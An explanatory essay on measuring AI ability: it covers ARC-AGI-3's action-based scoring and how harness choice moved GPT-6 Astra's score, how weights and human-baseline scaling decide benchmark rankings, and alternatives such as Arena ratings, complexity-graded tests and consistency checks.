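ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people more directly. Its 135 puzzle games come without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's new model scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

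The score for each level of a game is

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>),

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is a human baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so ARC Prize doesn't penalise a model for thinking longer or using tools.

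The baseline comes from a study of 458 members of the public. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the number of actions the second-best player took on each level. But one lucky early choice could determine that number, so ARC Prize switched to the median player. This change and a higher cap on the score for each level together raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point.

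The median covers only players who finished the level, so a score of 100% represents a typical successful player rather than a typical player overall. In one of the public games, only 2 of 14 people reached the end. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scored 60% on them would therefore beat the average tester but fall below the "human baseline".

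Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The table gives some of the results at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
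|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that without them, the model had to work out the game again on every move.

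ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, so it is better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. It is arguably also fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players could remember their earlier thinking.

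It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%.

The benchmark's designers had good reason to distrust harnesses. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a hand-made harness that raised an earlier model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the skill came from the people who built the harness. The Provider Adapter is different because OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products.

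Once a model beats the baseline, it soon reaches the maximum score, and doing even better doesn't raise it. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 18 gets the maximum of 115% for the level, and so does one that takes 10 or 2. A whole game can't score more than 100%. momom2, an online commentator, complains that this prevents the benchmark from measuring superhuman performance. The designers introduced the cap so that a model that found a two-action trick by chance couldn't make up for poor play elsewhere.

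The action counts show some of what the capped scores don't. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But every level has a shortest solution, which limits how much the counts can improve. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

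### How weights choose a winner

Claims about general ability usually rest on an average of several tests, and the average needs weights. Suppose two models take two tests.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Equal weights | Weights of 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 72 |
| Model B | 70 | 78 | 74 | 74.8 |

Model A has the higher average if test 1 gets more than about 47% of the weight, and model B does if test 1 gets less. If B had scored at least 90 on test 1, it would have dominated A and the weights wouldn't have mattered.

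Scaling results by human scores can introduce weights that nobody set deliberately. *VISTA* (2026) describes a game benchmark called AI GameStore, which scales each game so that the median person scores 100. Suppose the median person scores 90 on test 1 and 60 on test 2. With the same scaling, each raw point on test 2 counts 1.5 times as much as a raw point on test 1. If Model A matches the median person, it gets 100 on both tests. If Model B gets about 78 on test 1 and 130 on test 2, it averages 104 and ranks above Model A.

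Dividing the scores by 90 and 60 ranks the models exactly as weights of 40% and 60% do, because each point counts for more on the test that people find harder. If a different group of people had scored the same on both tests, A would have won. The ranking therefore depends on which people took the tests, even though comparing models with humans sounds like a neutral way to combine the results.

ARC-AGI-3 sets some of its weights openly. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first, because the first is a tutorial that a model can sometimes pass by luck. Squaring the ratio of actions also affects the ranking. Suppose the human baseline is 30 actions on each of two levels that count equally. Model C takes 45 actions on each level, while model D takes 30 on one and 120 on the other.

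| | Average ratio | Average squared ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 67% | 44% |
| Model D | 62.5% | 53% |

C scores higher without squaring because it is never very slow, but D scores higher with squaring because it matches the baseline once and its slow level was worth little either way. The paper uses squaring on the grounds that half marks are too generous for a model that needs twice as many actions as a person. That is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about how bad inefficiency is, which the games provide no way to settle.

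Benchmark stitching uses statistics to put many models' results on many tests onto a single scale, so nobody has to set weights by hand. Genewein and colleagues consider it a sound basis for forecasts. Somebody still has to choose the tests, though, and a scale made mostly from coding tests will mostly measure coding.

### Yardsticks without a human score

Some measures don't use human scores. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, for which Bloom selected the problems, counts how many open problems a system can solve. It needs no human score for comparison because a system that solves even one problem has done something no one was known to have done before.

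A simple count of solved problems would rank a system that solved three neglected problems above one that solved a single problem specialists had worked on for decades. Whoever uses the set of problems has to decide whether that ranking is right. Once somebody publishes a solution, later models may have learned it from their training data, so someone has to choose new problems.

Head-to-head ratings have no top score, so they can keep rising however strong the systems become. In a game, the rules decide each winner, but a system with a high average score against its usual opponents can still be highly exploitable, as KataGo was. For general-purpose models, the Arena website shows people two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. It then turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

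IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the ratings for 12 to 18 October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the overall list with 1525 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 1507. By the usual formula for such ratings, an 18-point lead means winning about 53% of votes. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first for front-end web development and GPT-6 Astra second.

IT之家 notes that the ratings reflect users' preferences rather than absolute ability. Arena therefore needs no human scores for comparison, but it depends entirely on human judges, and its results can change with who votes and what they ask. Its unlimited scale is also less useful than it looks, because if a voter can't follow the proofs two systems write, the vote may go to the system that sounds more confident.

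A test can instead grade tasks by their complexity. Genewein and colleagues describe SuperARC, which generates tasks at different levels of Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure that Legg and Hutter use to set their weights. To do well, a system has to find a compact description of a pattern and use it to predict what comes next. Since a computer can always generate more complex patterns, Genewein and colleagues think such tests could keep measuring improvement beyond the human level.

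But program length isn't the same as difficulty. A short program can print a million digits of π, so the digits are simple by this measure, even though someone who didn't recognise them would see no pattern. A random string is as complex as a string of its length can be, but it has no pattern to find. Test designers therefore have to choose which kinds of pattern to include. They also need a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter did, and a way of estimating complexity.

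In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed consistency checks as a way to find mistakes in systems that people can't grade. The checks test whether a system's answers to related questions fit together, so they need neither a human score nor the right answer. The researchers found that a chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get worse over time. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

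Paleka and other colleagues extended the method to forecasting in 2024, measuring a forecaster's inconsistency by how much money a gambler could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win. For each party, a gambler can sell the forecaster a 60-cent bet that pays $1 if that party wins. The gambler receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making a profit of at least 20 cents.

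Checking forecasts for inconsistencies depends less on the evaluator than the other measures do, because an inconsistency is a mistake whichever party the evaluator supports. But people still have to choose which questions to compare and judge how serious each inconsistency is. For example, a few percentage points may matter much more in a forecast of war than in a forecast of rain.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. A forecaster who was certain that nothing would ever change could pass every logical check and still miss every event that mattered. Paleka and colleagues found that, among the language models they tested, the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate when scored against the actual outcomes. That makes consistency a useful proxy for accuracy when the outcomes are years away, but the relationship might not hold if developers trained forecasters to pass the checks.
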